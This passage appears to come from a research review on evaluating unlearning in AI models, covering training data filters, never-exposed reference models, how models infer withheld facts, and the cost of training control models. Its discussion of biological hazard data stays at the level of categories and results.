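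Even a request about a single song runs into this problem. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSlate, a benchmark built around requests to stop a model from reciting a song or book. The person making the request can name the work, but can't say which parts of a trillion-token corpus taught the model to recite it. Jha and colleagues found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file and a sandwich review, as well as on lyrics websites. In one training corpus, five-word matches from at least 147 documents covered 94% of the song. Parts of a song can also appear in a corpus older than the song itself. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched such a corpus because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

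One study picked 50 works for each of six language models to forget and compared ways of choosing the forget set, the text used for unlearning. Some methods searched a large corpus for text that resembled the works, while another used the exact passages on which the model would later be tested. With an unlearning method related to NPO, the search-based forget sets reduced the number of unwanted passages that the models could recite by about 21% on average, but they also removed 23% to 26% of the passages from other works, which the models were supposed to keep. Using the test passages removed 99% of the unwanted passages and 86% of the others. Another unlearning method removed many more of the unwanted passages with the same search results, but it also suppressed most of the other works.

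Jha and colleagues did not retrain any models without the passages, so the damage to other works may come from the unlearning methods. A retrained model might still recite other songs well. But the passages are also hard to find when retraining. A reference model trained without the lyrics websites would still have read much of the song elsewhere.

### Where hazardous knowledge ends

A song's text can be searched for, but withholding a dangerous skill also requires someone to decide which data count as hazardous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for biological data, mainly to control access to new datasets. Level 0 covers almost all data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and level 4 includes measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic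 virus more transmissible than its natural form.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, which is evidence against the levels' assumption that a model needs measurements of what a virus does to predict its behavior. The levels also reflect a judgment about benefits. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, even though the data would be no less hazardous than before, because sharing it would then do a lot of good.

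Maiwald and colleagues measured how much the breadth of the filter matters for models trained on protein sequences. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the database. Their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. At 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the wide one by 0.161, so removing 42 times as much data had about 1.6 times the effect. The wide filter changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.006 nats. The team trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Proteins are also easier to filter than web text, because the database records which organism each one comes from.

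Some questions will involve material from both sides of the line, wherever it is drawn. BLUR includes ambiguous questions, like the one about Botox and migraines, and pairs that combine a question about forgotten material with an ordinary one. After gradient ascent on the WMDP papers, a model's answers to ordinary questions recovered 23% of the wording of the original model's answers. This fell to 6% when the ordinary question was paired with a hazardous one. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with unlearning, because the original model would also have had to divide its answer between two questions, and Hu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for it.

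Another BLUR test is easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues took ordinary exam questions and replaced one wrong answer with a term from the hazardous papers, so a question about abstract algebra might include the viral enzyme "Mpro" as an option. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for a model unlearned with RMU, but changed by less than two points for the other methods. The correct answers hadn't changed, so the RMU model was probably reacting to the inserted term. Hu and colleagues expect a retrained model to behave predictably in such cases, but didn't train one to check.

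### Word lists and document classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of terms, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for *Deep Ignorance*. Looking up words takes very little computing power. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the whole filtering process, including a classifier, added less than 1% to the computation. Any such list misses hazardous pages written in everyday words and removes harmless pages that use its terms.

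Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried scoring each document by the density of dangerous names in it, so that one mention in a long article would count for little. Adding this score to their classifier brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same pages.

A document classifier can recognize a hazardous explanation that contains none of the listed terms. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested classifiers that read text with a language model, as well as a method called *holdout loss*. Holdout loss uses an ordinary language model and a copy specialized in harmful text, and flags a document if the specialized copy predicts it much better. It can miss a harmful document that is unlike the examples used to make the copy, and it can flag harmless writing in the style of those examples.

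Even an accurate document classifier can only keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of a collection of educational web pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those pages were medical. About 77% of all the pages contained at least one medical token. Filtering whole documents therefore either discards a lot of unrelated text or leaves many medical passages in the corpus.

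Missing even a small amount of the target data can matter a lot. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish ones, but deliberately left some of those unlabeled so that the filter would miss them. Even a few missed stories made the filtered model much better at predicting Spanish.

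### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens to keep a model from learning medicine while leaving its knowledge of biology intact. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Biology represented the neighboring science that a filter should spare. They based their definition of medicine largely on the exams they planned to use as tests. It includes virology, human physiology and neurology, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy.

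To label tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a *sparse autoencoder* made for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's activations into thousands of features, few of which are active on any one token. Claude models wrote a description of each feature and classified it as medical or not. Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical ones. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features had activations four standard deviations above average on it. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. This let them label all of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

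Running a model of that size over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens. It combines two small language models, one that reads forward and one that reads backward, because the words on either side of a term like "virus" show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on educational web pages was 0.89.

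They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. *Loss masking* lets the model read them but doesn't train it to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a placeholder. Removal makes a better reference model, because a model trained with loss masking still uses the medical words to predict the text around them and may learn something about them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they tested removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical text, filtering tokens consistently harmed the prediction of biology papers less than filtering documents did. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions and about the same on other sciences. When asked how adults usually get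 botulism, the model trained with loss masking generated an answer that listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's best-known number is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text for the largest model trained with removal. They took that model's loss on medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

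slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The filtered model took about 7,000 times as long to train as an unfiltered model would need to match its medical predictions on the same hardware. With document filtering, the ratio was about 30. Both ratios grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

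The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate appears to extend the curve beyond the measured models. In the training recipe used, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation would therefore be smaller than any in the main series.

Loss can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. A token-filtered model is never trained to predict medical words, so it may give them very low probabilities even where it could have worked out the right one. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives loss masking an unfair advantage on this measure, so they also gave the largest models exams and open-ended questions.

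The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't measure how much training it would take to undo the filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model unlearned with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

### Errors in the labels

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random to find out how much labeling errors matter. The classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Raising the error rate even slightly above that made filtering much less effective, and further increases had a smaller effect.

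One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold until it removes nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can then learn the harmless subjects from what is left. This brought models closer to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at everything else, but stricter filters also made them somewhat worse overall.

Detailed labels may not be necessary. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well, which is encouraging for subjects that lack a good set of features to start from. Timing mattered more than label detail. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start, so filtering only the later stages would produce a poor reference.

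Random errors may be less harmful than the errors real classifiers make. If a classifier misses 5% of medical tokens at random, the model sees scattered words from many subjects, but if it consistently misses one kind of page, such as forum posts written in slang, the model can learn everything those pages contain.

### Measuring each document's influence

Word lists and classifiers look for text about a subject, but text that contributes to a skill may be about something else. An alternative is to measure how much each document contributes to the model's performance on a chosen test:

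influence of a document = score of a model trained with it − score of a model trained without it

Calculating this exactly would require a new training run for every document, so researchers estimate it from gradients, which show how giving the document slightly more weight in training would change the score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some of the most influential examples for a fact didn't state the fact. They helped the model by showing what kind of answer usually goes with that kind of question, so a topic filter would likely leave them in the training data.

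Influence scores also lead to both kinds of error. If ten documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes little, so all ten can have low scores and remain in the corpus. A harmless document can get a high score just because it shares common words with the test.

Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues that shows how much dropping whole documents can harm a model. To make a small language model's output less toxic, Coalson's team ranked its training documents by their influence on toxicity. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the team instead penalized about 2% of tokens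 during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 and the model stayed fluent.

Matlin and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that influence scores beat a low-compute token classifier once the compute needed to calculate the scores is included. The other evidence mostly comes from fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to retrain on repeatedly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed the most influential examples of harmful advice and retrained 12 times for each experiment. Its strong baseline was a classifier for harmful text, whose probabilities were also very informative about which examples were unsafe. *Concept Influence* (2026) changed a model's behavior more successfully by removing data linked to influential concepts than by using standard influence scores. Both papers study model behavior, so they don't show that the method can remove a body of scientific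 knowledge.

Using influence to build a reference model has another problem. The ranking depends on the test questions, so the filter may remove whatever helps with those questions and leave the rest of the subject in place. The reference model would then score low on that test but still be able to answer other questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that calculating influence from half of its questions worked as well as using all of them, but this is limited reassurance because both halves came from the same set.

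### Whether a filter can spare neighboring science

Researchers disagree about how precise filtering can be. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found no significant loss on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the *Deep Ignorance* models kept most of their general abilities. But an Anthropic employee who works on misuse safeguards has since said publicly that the company didn't adopt filtering as its main defense against chemical and biological weapons because removing only directly relevant text had little effect. The employee said that removing enough to make a difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. A researcher from the *Deep Ignorance* project replied that Anthropic had published too little detail to settle the matter. In that project, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text restored most of the harmless knowledge lost.

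A wider filter doesn't always make a capability much harder to relearn. Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and others without its articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Models trained with the narrower filter needed 85 million tokens of biology fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model, and those trained with the wider filter needed 92 million, only about 8% more.

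The optimistic results don't fully answer the objection, because they test related science that isn't close to the material being filtered. A model can pass college biology exams without the knowledge a vaccine researcher needs, and the word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine". Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right when the same information is both useful and dangerous. The evidence so far supports the claim that a filter can spare general biology, but doesn't show that it can spare legitimate work on dangerous pathogens. Researchers and attackers need some of the same facts, and no filter could remove those without affecting the legitimate work.

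This matters less for a reference model than for a product, but people using the reference still need to know what else it is missing, because that affects the false-positive floor.

### What filter errors do to the floor

Suppose that, after elicitation, an original model answers 70% of a set of hazardous questions correctly and an unlearned model answers 50%. The table applies the formula for the share of knowledge retained, using three possible reference models. All the numbers are invented.

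| Reference model | Score | Share the unlearned model seems to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks only the hazardous material | 40% | 33% |
| Leaky filter, has read some of it | 48% | 9% |
| Over-wide filter, also lacks ordinary biology | 30% | 50% |

If the filter misses relevant data, the reference model learns some of the capability and scores too high, which makes a failed removal look almost complete. Withholding too much data lowers the reference score too far, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the capability the tested model retained.

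Checking whether a filter removes harmless text is much easier than checking whether it misses hazardous text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. Estimating what a filter misses requires reading documents that it let through, and hazardous ones are rare. If one in 100,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, yet a corpus of 400 million documents would contain about 4,000.

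A developer who isn't sure which data to withhold can train two references, one with a narrow filter and one with a wide filter, as Maiwald and colleagues did. If an unlearned model scores clearly above the narrow reference, it has probably retained hazardous knowledge, since the narrow reference scored lower despite having read some of the material that the wide filter removes. A score no higher than the wide reference's gives no sign of retained knowledge, provided that the unlearned model isn't simply damaged. How to interpret a score in between depends on which data should have been withheld.

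Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other text, and the probes did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. The filtered models did worse when the probe had to tell neurology from infectious disease. A test of distinctions within a subject should therefore separate the controls better than a test of whether a model can recognize the subject.

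## Working out withheld knowledge from permitted data

Even if a filter removed every document containing a hazardous fact, a model might still work the fact out from the remaining documents. It could infer the fact during training from hints scattered across many documents, or generalize to it from related examples. It could also reason to it when asked. A model that never saw the withheld data can therefore do well on a test of that material, even if the filter missed nothing and the questions contain no clues.

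### Hints scattered across training documents

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can work out a fact that no single training document states. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five cities with code names such as "City 50337". The five were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single statement revealed a location. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

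They then asked the model which city each name stood for. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five cities. The model could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a local food from options that included foods from neighboring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, although the training statements never mentioned food.

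The model apparently made these inferences during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the statements in a prompt, without letting GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning, it could not identify the cities. A current reasoning model could probably identify them from a prompt, since a few distances are enough to locate a city.

In another task, the model trained on individual coin flips and had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine evidence from more than 100 training examples. The probabilities given by 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4 identified the right coin. A filter that checks documents one at a time would have no basis for removing any of those examples.

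Inferring a dangerous technique would be harder than either task. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, and only had to connect those facts with a new name. The fine-tuning data was also almost all relevant evidence, whereas hints in a pretraining corpus would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents. On a less clearly defined task, identifying a mixture of two unnamed arithmetic functions, the model beat the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in dangerous settings. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and both are now far behind the best models.

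In later experiments, models made broader inferences, mostly about how they should behave. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes several of these experiments by Betley and colleagues. After fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, models could state that the code they wrote was insecure. After fine-tuning on 19th-century bird names, a model acted in general as if it came from the 19th century. Such a model presumably still has its modern knowledge, so a tester shouldn't take its old-fashioned answers as evidence of ignorance. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a model's related ability to use facts from earlier in its training to explain later examples. None of these experiments measures how many hazardous facts a model could assemble from a filtered pretraining corpus.

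### Generalizing from related examples

Models of biological sequences can generalize to a withheld organism because its relatives have similar sequences. The best-known case is Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and applied the tests to a version of Evo 2 with seven billion parameters.

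They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all the species in a viral genus except one, then measured how well it predicted the genomes of the missing species. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, it predicted them about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its pretraining data. A filter that removed a single species and left its relatives in place would therefore achieve little. Generalizing to a whole missing genus was much harder. In one viral family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 20%. In another family, 2,000 steps did not lower it significantly.

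Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect viral proteins. The score was the correlation between its ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Evo 2's own outputs scored 0.034, and fine-tuning it on the kind of virus withheld from its training data raised this to 0.164. But a linear probe on its activations scored 0.159 without fine-tuning, about as high as ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses. They concluded that the knowledge was already in Evo 2's activations.

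Their own control weakens this conclusion. They ran the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model that isn't trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher, so Llama must have scored about 0.104. Llama therefore reached nearly two-thirds of Evo 2's score, probably because the probe itself learned from thousands of labeled mutations. In a test of predicting a virus strain's virulence, the best correlations were 0.46 for Evo 2 and about 0.26 for Llama.

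Evo 2's advantage over Llama could come from general patterns in DNA that it learned from permitted organisms, so it isn't evidence that withheld genomes got into the training data. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on almost 94,000 sequences of the virus used in the virulence test, the best score rose by only about 5%. A probe whose score changes so little after training on withheld material can't show whether a model was trained on it.

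The larger problem is that there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare against. Wei and colleagues compared it with ESM-2, which has a different design and models proteins instead of DNA. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 also does relatively poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so it is easier to match. The fine-tuned model's score of 0.164 on the mutation test would be an almost complete recovery if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.17, but most of the ability would still be missing if it would have scored 0.45. Nobody knows which is closer. Either way, the ability is modest in practice. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse.

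### Protein models with matched controls

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models with and without viral proteins at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models used ESM-2's design and had the same number of training steps.

From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones, or 36% as much (confidence interval 13% to 60%). On mutations in other proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones. Larger filtered models therefore got better at a subject they had never seen, but fell further behind the unfiltered models.

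How much a filtered model can generalize depends on what it is asked to predict. Filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of viral fitness, perhaps because all proteins obey the same physics. It also depends on how much the model would have learned from the withheld data. About 78% of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting viral sequences came from one viral family, which the unfiltered models had learned best.

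Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether further training on permitted data could bring out the withheld ability. They fine-tuned the largest models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. This sounds like a large recovery, but the same training also helped the unfiltered model. Their figures imply the following comparison:

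| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | about 0.26 | about 0.31 |
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Gap | about 0.12 | 0.091 |

When both models received the same treatment, the gap shrank by only about a fifth. Most of the filtered model's gain came from learning the task, which would have helped any model.

Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences themselves was far more effective, restoring almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even at the largest size. For models of this kind, permitted data is a poor substitute for the missing data. This may not apply to a language model, which can also learn general principles from textbooks and reason with them.

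### Models that know nothing after a certain date

One way to test whether a model can reason its way to a discovery is to train it only on text written before the discovery was made. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a test in February 2026. A developer would train a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

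Independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis, trained on text from before 1900. Hla described experimental results that physicists of the time could have observed, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics texts.

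One near miss is weak evidence that the model derived anything. Someone who knows the right answer can easily read it into a vague phrase, and a model that makes many guesses will sometimes come close. A model can also produce fluent explanations of things it knows nothing about. For example, the model in *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Hla's prompt also included Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which was part of the creative work behind general relativity.

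Computer programs are easier to grade because the tester can run them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it and smaller models like it a few example Python programs, then asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

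The models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, but slowly improved with scale. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest this shows some understanding of inverse functions, but it could also be a lucky edit, since the model had 100 attempts.

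The date limit is hard to enforce. Although the team filtered out text with signs of a later origin, the 13-billion-parameter model had still learned some details about World War II and the United Nations. Later text can get in through modern introductions to old books and through files with the wrong date. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of Hla's models, states that the standard version of its base model was trained on some text from after 1900. If such a model correctly answers a question about later physics, it could be recalling the answer rather than working it out.

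Checking what a historical model has read requires the same two controls as any other test for missing knowledge. Developers often measure a model's surprisal (how improbable it rates a text) on descriptions of events from different years, expecting it to rise after the cutoff. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840, the rise began before that date because many of its sources stop in 1820. Surprisal also rose in a comparison model trained on a collection that included the book used for the test, so the rise alone doesn't show a cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) therefore adds questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal leakage, but wrong answers are informative only if the model can recall events from before it.

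A model may also fail to derive a discovery simply because it is weak, for example because it learned from garbled text. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation as their historical model. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models on knowledge tests. They suspect that scanning errors and the choice of subjects in old texts explain some of the remaining gap. In their experiments, training on standard machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions.

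Researchers disagree about whether such failures reveal a deeper limit. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions. Zhang reports a July 2026 experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned a different wrong law for each planetary system. In June, *InquiTree* (2026) reported that AI agents faltered on research problems from papers published after their training cutoffs, though it used only 30 papers and the later ones may have been harder.

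Stronger models have already produced results that weren't in their training data. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, but noted that it still combined ideas from existing mathematics. Combining existing ideas is enough to defeat a data filter if the model can reconstruct the withheld hazardous method from known parts. The failures of small historical models are therefore weak evidence about what a frontier model could reconstruct.

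### What it means for knowledge to be absent

If a model can derive an answer it never saw, whether it lacks the knowledge depends on what "lacks" means. It may lack *exposure*, meaning that its training data did not contain the answer. It may lack *stored knowledge*, meaning that its weights do not hold the answer in a form that it or a probe could use directly. Or it may lack *ability*, meaning that it can't produce the answer even with time to reason. A model can lack one of these without lacking another, as the table shows.

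| Case | Exposed | Stored | Able to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that read a paper and remembers it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model unlearned with RMU | Yes | Mostly | Rarely, until someone fine-tunes it |
| GPT-3.5 after training on distances to City 50337 | No | Often | Often |
| A model that multiplies two long numbers for the first time | No | No | Yes |

"Never-exposed" describes only a model's training history. GPT-3.5 learned and stored the fact that City 50337 is Paris without being exposed to it, so a probe that found this link would be working correctly. The finding would be a false positive only if the tester took it as evidence that the answer was in the training data.

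Stored knowledge is hard to define precisely when a fact can be derived from others. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact has been removed from a model if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. This works well for someone's date of birth, because only a few documents mention it. But if a law of physics were different, measurements throughout the permitted data would be different too, and so would the weights. Even a model that had never read a statement of the law would fail to meet the definition, so the definition can't be used for facts that follow from others.

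A tester can get some idea of whether an answer is stored or derived by comparing a model's immediate answers with those it gives after reasoning at length. If the model fails when it has to answer at once but succeeds after working through the problem, it may have derived the answer. But writing things out can also help a model recall something it has read. A never-exposed model helps because any improvement it shows after reasoning can't come from recalling the withheld text.

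Whether a test should count derived knowledge depends on its purpose. For a deletion request, a correct answer doesn't indicate failure if a retrained model can also derive it. But a developer worried about weapons needs to know whether the model can answer, however it does so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original model answers 72% of a set of hazardous questions, an unlearned model 61% and a never-exposed model 60%. The share retained is (61 − 60) ÷ (72 − 60), or about 8%, so unlearning removed nearly all of what the model had learned from the hazardous documents, yet it still answers 61% of the questions. Subtracting the false-positive floor, here 60%, excludes derived knowledge from the result, and that knowledge may account for most of the danger in releasing the model.

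Knowledge that users supply, as in the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, also changes what a model can do but not what it stores.

### Why stronger models should derive more

There is a good argument that stronger models will be able to derive more of what a filter withholds. Suppose that working out a withheld answer takes five steps, and that a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others:

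chance of deriving the answer = (chance of getting one step right)⁵

If working out a withheld fact takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time reaches the answer about 8% of the time. At 90% per step this rises to 59%, and at 99% to 95%. A moderate improvement in reasoning can therefore turn a fact that a model rarely works out into one that it usually does. A stronger model also learns more from the permitted text, so it may need fewer steps.

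This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it applies only to facts that follow from permitted ones. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't derive a random password, and many facts in biology require an experiment because theory can't yet predict the result. Such a reasoner would therefore still lack part of the withheld knowledge, and how much varies by subject.

The measurements so far give the argument mixed support. GPT-4 inferred more than GPT-3.5 from scattered hints. On three of the four tasks, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task itself, so its advantage seems to come from better inference. But Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in more than size. Levine and colleagues' historical models improved at programming with scale, though they started with almost no ability.

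The filtered protein models improved with size, but their gap to the unfiltered ones grew. On the mutation test, the figures imply almost no gap at 8 million parameters and a gap of 0.124 at 3 billion. Larger filtered models therefore matched a smaller share of their unfiltered counterparts' ability. The smallest models were too weak to learn much from viral proteins, so filtering those proteins out made little difference. Rathi and Radford likewise found that filtering out medical text set larger language models further back. In both cases, the models answered without intermediate steps, so they could not benefit from the kind of reasoning the argument is about.

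A larger model learns more from hazardous documents if it reads them, which widens the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, but it can also work out more without them, which narrows the gap. Which effect is stronger may change as models become better at reasoning. A false-positive floor measured on a small filtered model is therefore an unreliable estimate of the floor for a frontier model, and is probably too low if the frontier model has time to reason.

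## What a control costs for the largest models, and what developers have disclosed

The most direct way to find the false-positive floor for a frontier model is to train the same model again without the hazardous text. A standard formula gives the approximate amount of computation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations (multiplications or additions) per parameter for each token. Two are used to multiply the parameter by a number and add the result to a total, and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. O'Brien and colleagues trained each *Deep Ignorance* model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

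The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A full control for Grok 4 would take about as much computation as 22,000 *Deep Ignorance* models. Epoch AI describes even its most confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, and an error that large could put the true number as low as 7,000 or as high as 66,000. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a control for a frontier model from mid-2026 would take about as much computation as 110,000 *Deep Ignorance* models.

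### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip for one hour

The cost estimates assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which pretraining achieves 15% to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table applies these assumptions to four models, two of which are new entries. The first new entry, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025), has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so only those count toward the compute. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The second is the smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with 0.9 billion parameters and 5.03 trillion tokens. The figures for both cover pretraining only.

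| Model | Operations | *Deep Ignorance* models | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2.3 × 10²² | 1 | $27,000 to $130,000 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2.7 × 10²² | 1.2 | $32,000 to $150,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 130 | $3.6 million to $17 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 22,000 | $600 million to $2.8 billion |

The upper figure for Grok 4 may be too high because Denain and Wu chose their assumptions for two Chinese companies and a type of chip less efficient than those available to American developers. But reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does and costs more per operation.

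The price of a control is less daunting when compared with what developers already spend. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A control uses a recipe the developer has already settled on, so it doesn't need to repeat that research. One control for each model would have increased this spending by about 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller companies that spend a larger share on final runs.

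Each control serves only one topic. A developer could save money by training a single control without data on biology, chemistry or hacking, but that model might do badly on a biology question because it lacks chemistry knowledge. Its score would then be too low to serve as the floor for a model that lacks only the hazardous biology.

One run per topic also can't show how much scores vary by chance, and that variation differed several-fold between the model families that Yang and Yeung tested. Three runs give only a rough estimate, since a standard deviation calculated from three results is typically off by about half. For OpenAI in 2024, three controls for each of four topics would have meant twelve sets of training runs and cost about $6 billion, more than its entire research computing budget.

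If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a control that repeats today's largest run will take a fifth as much computation as next year's largest run, and a twenty-fifth as much as the largest run the year after. But a developer that waits until then to train the control will have decided long before whether to release the original model.

### The filter is the cheap part

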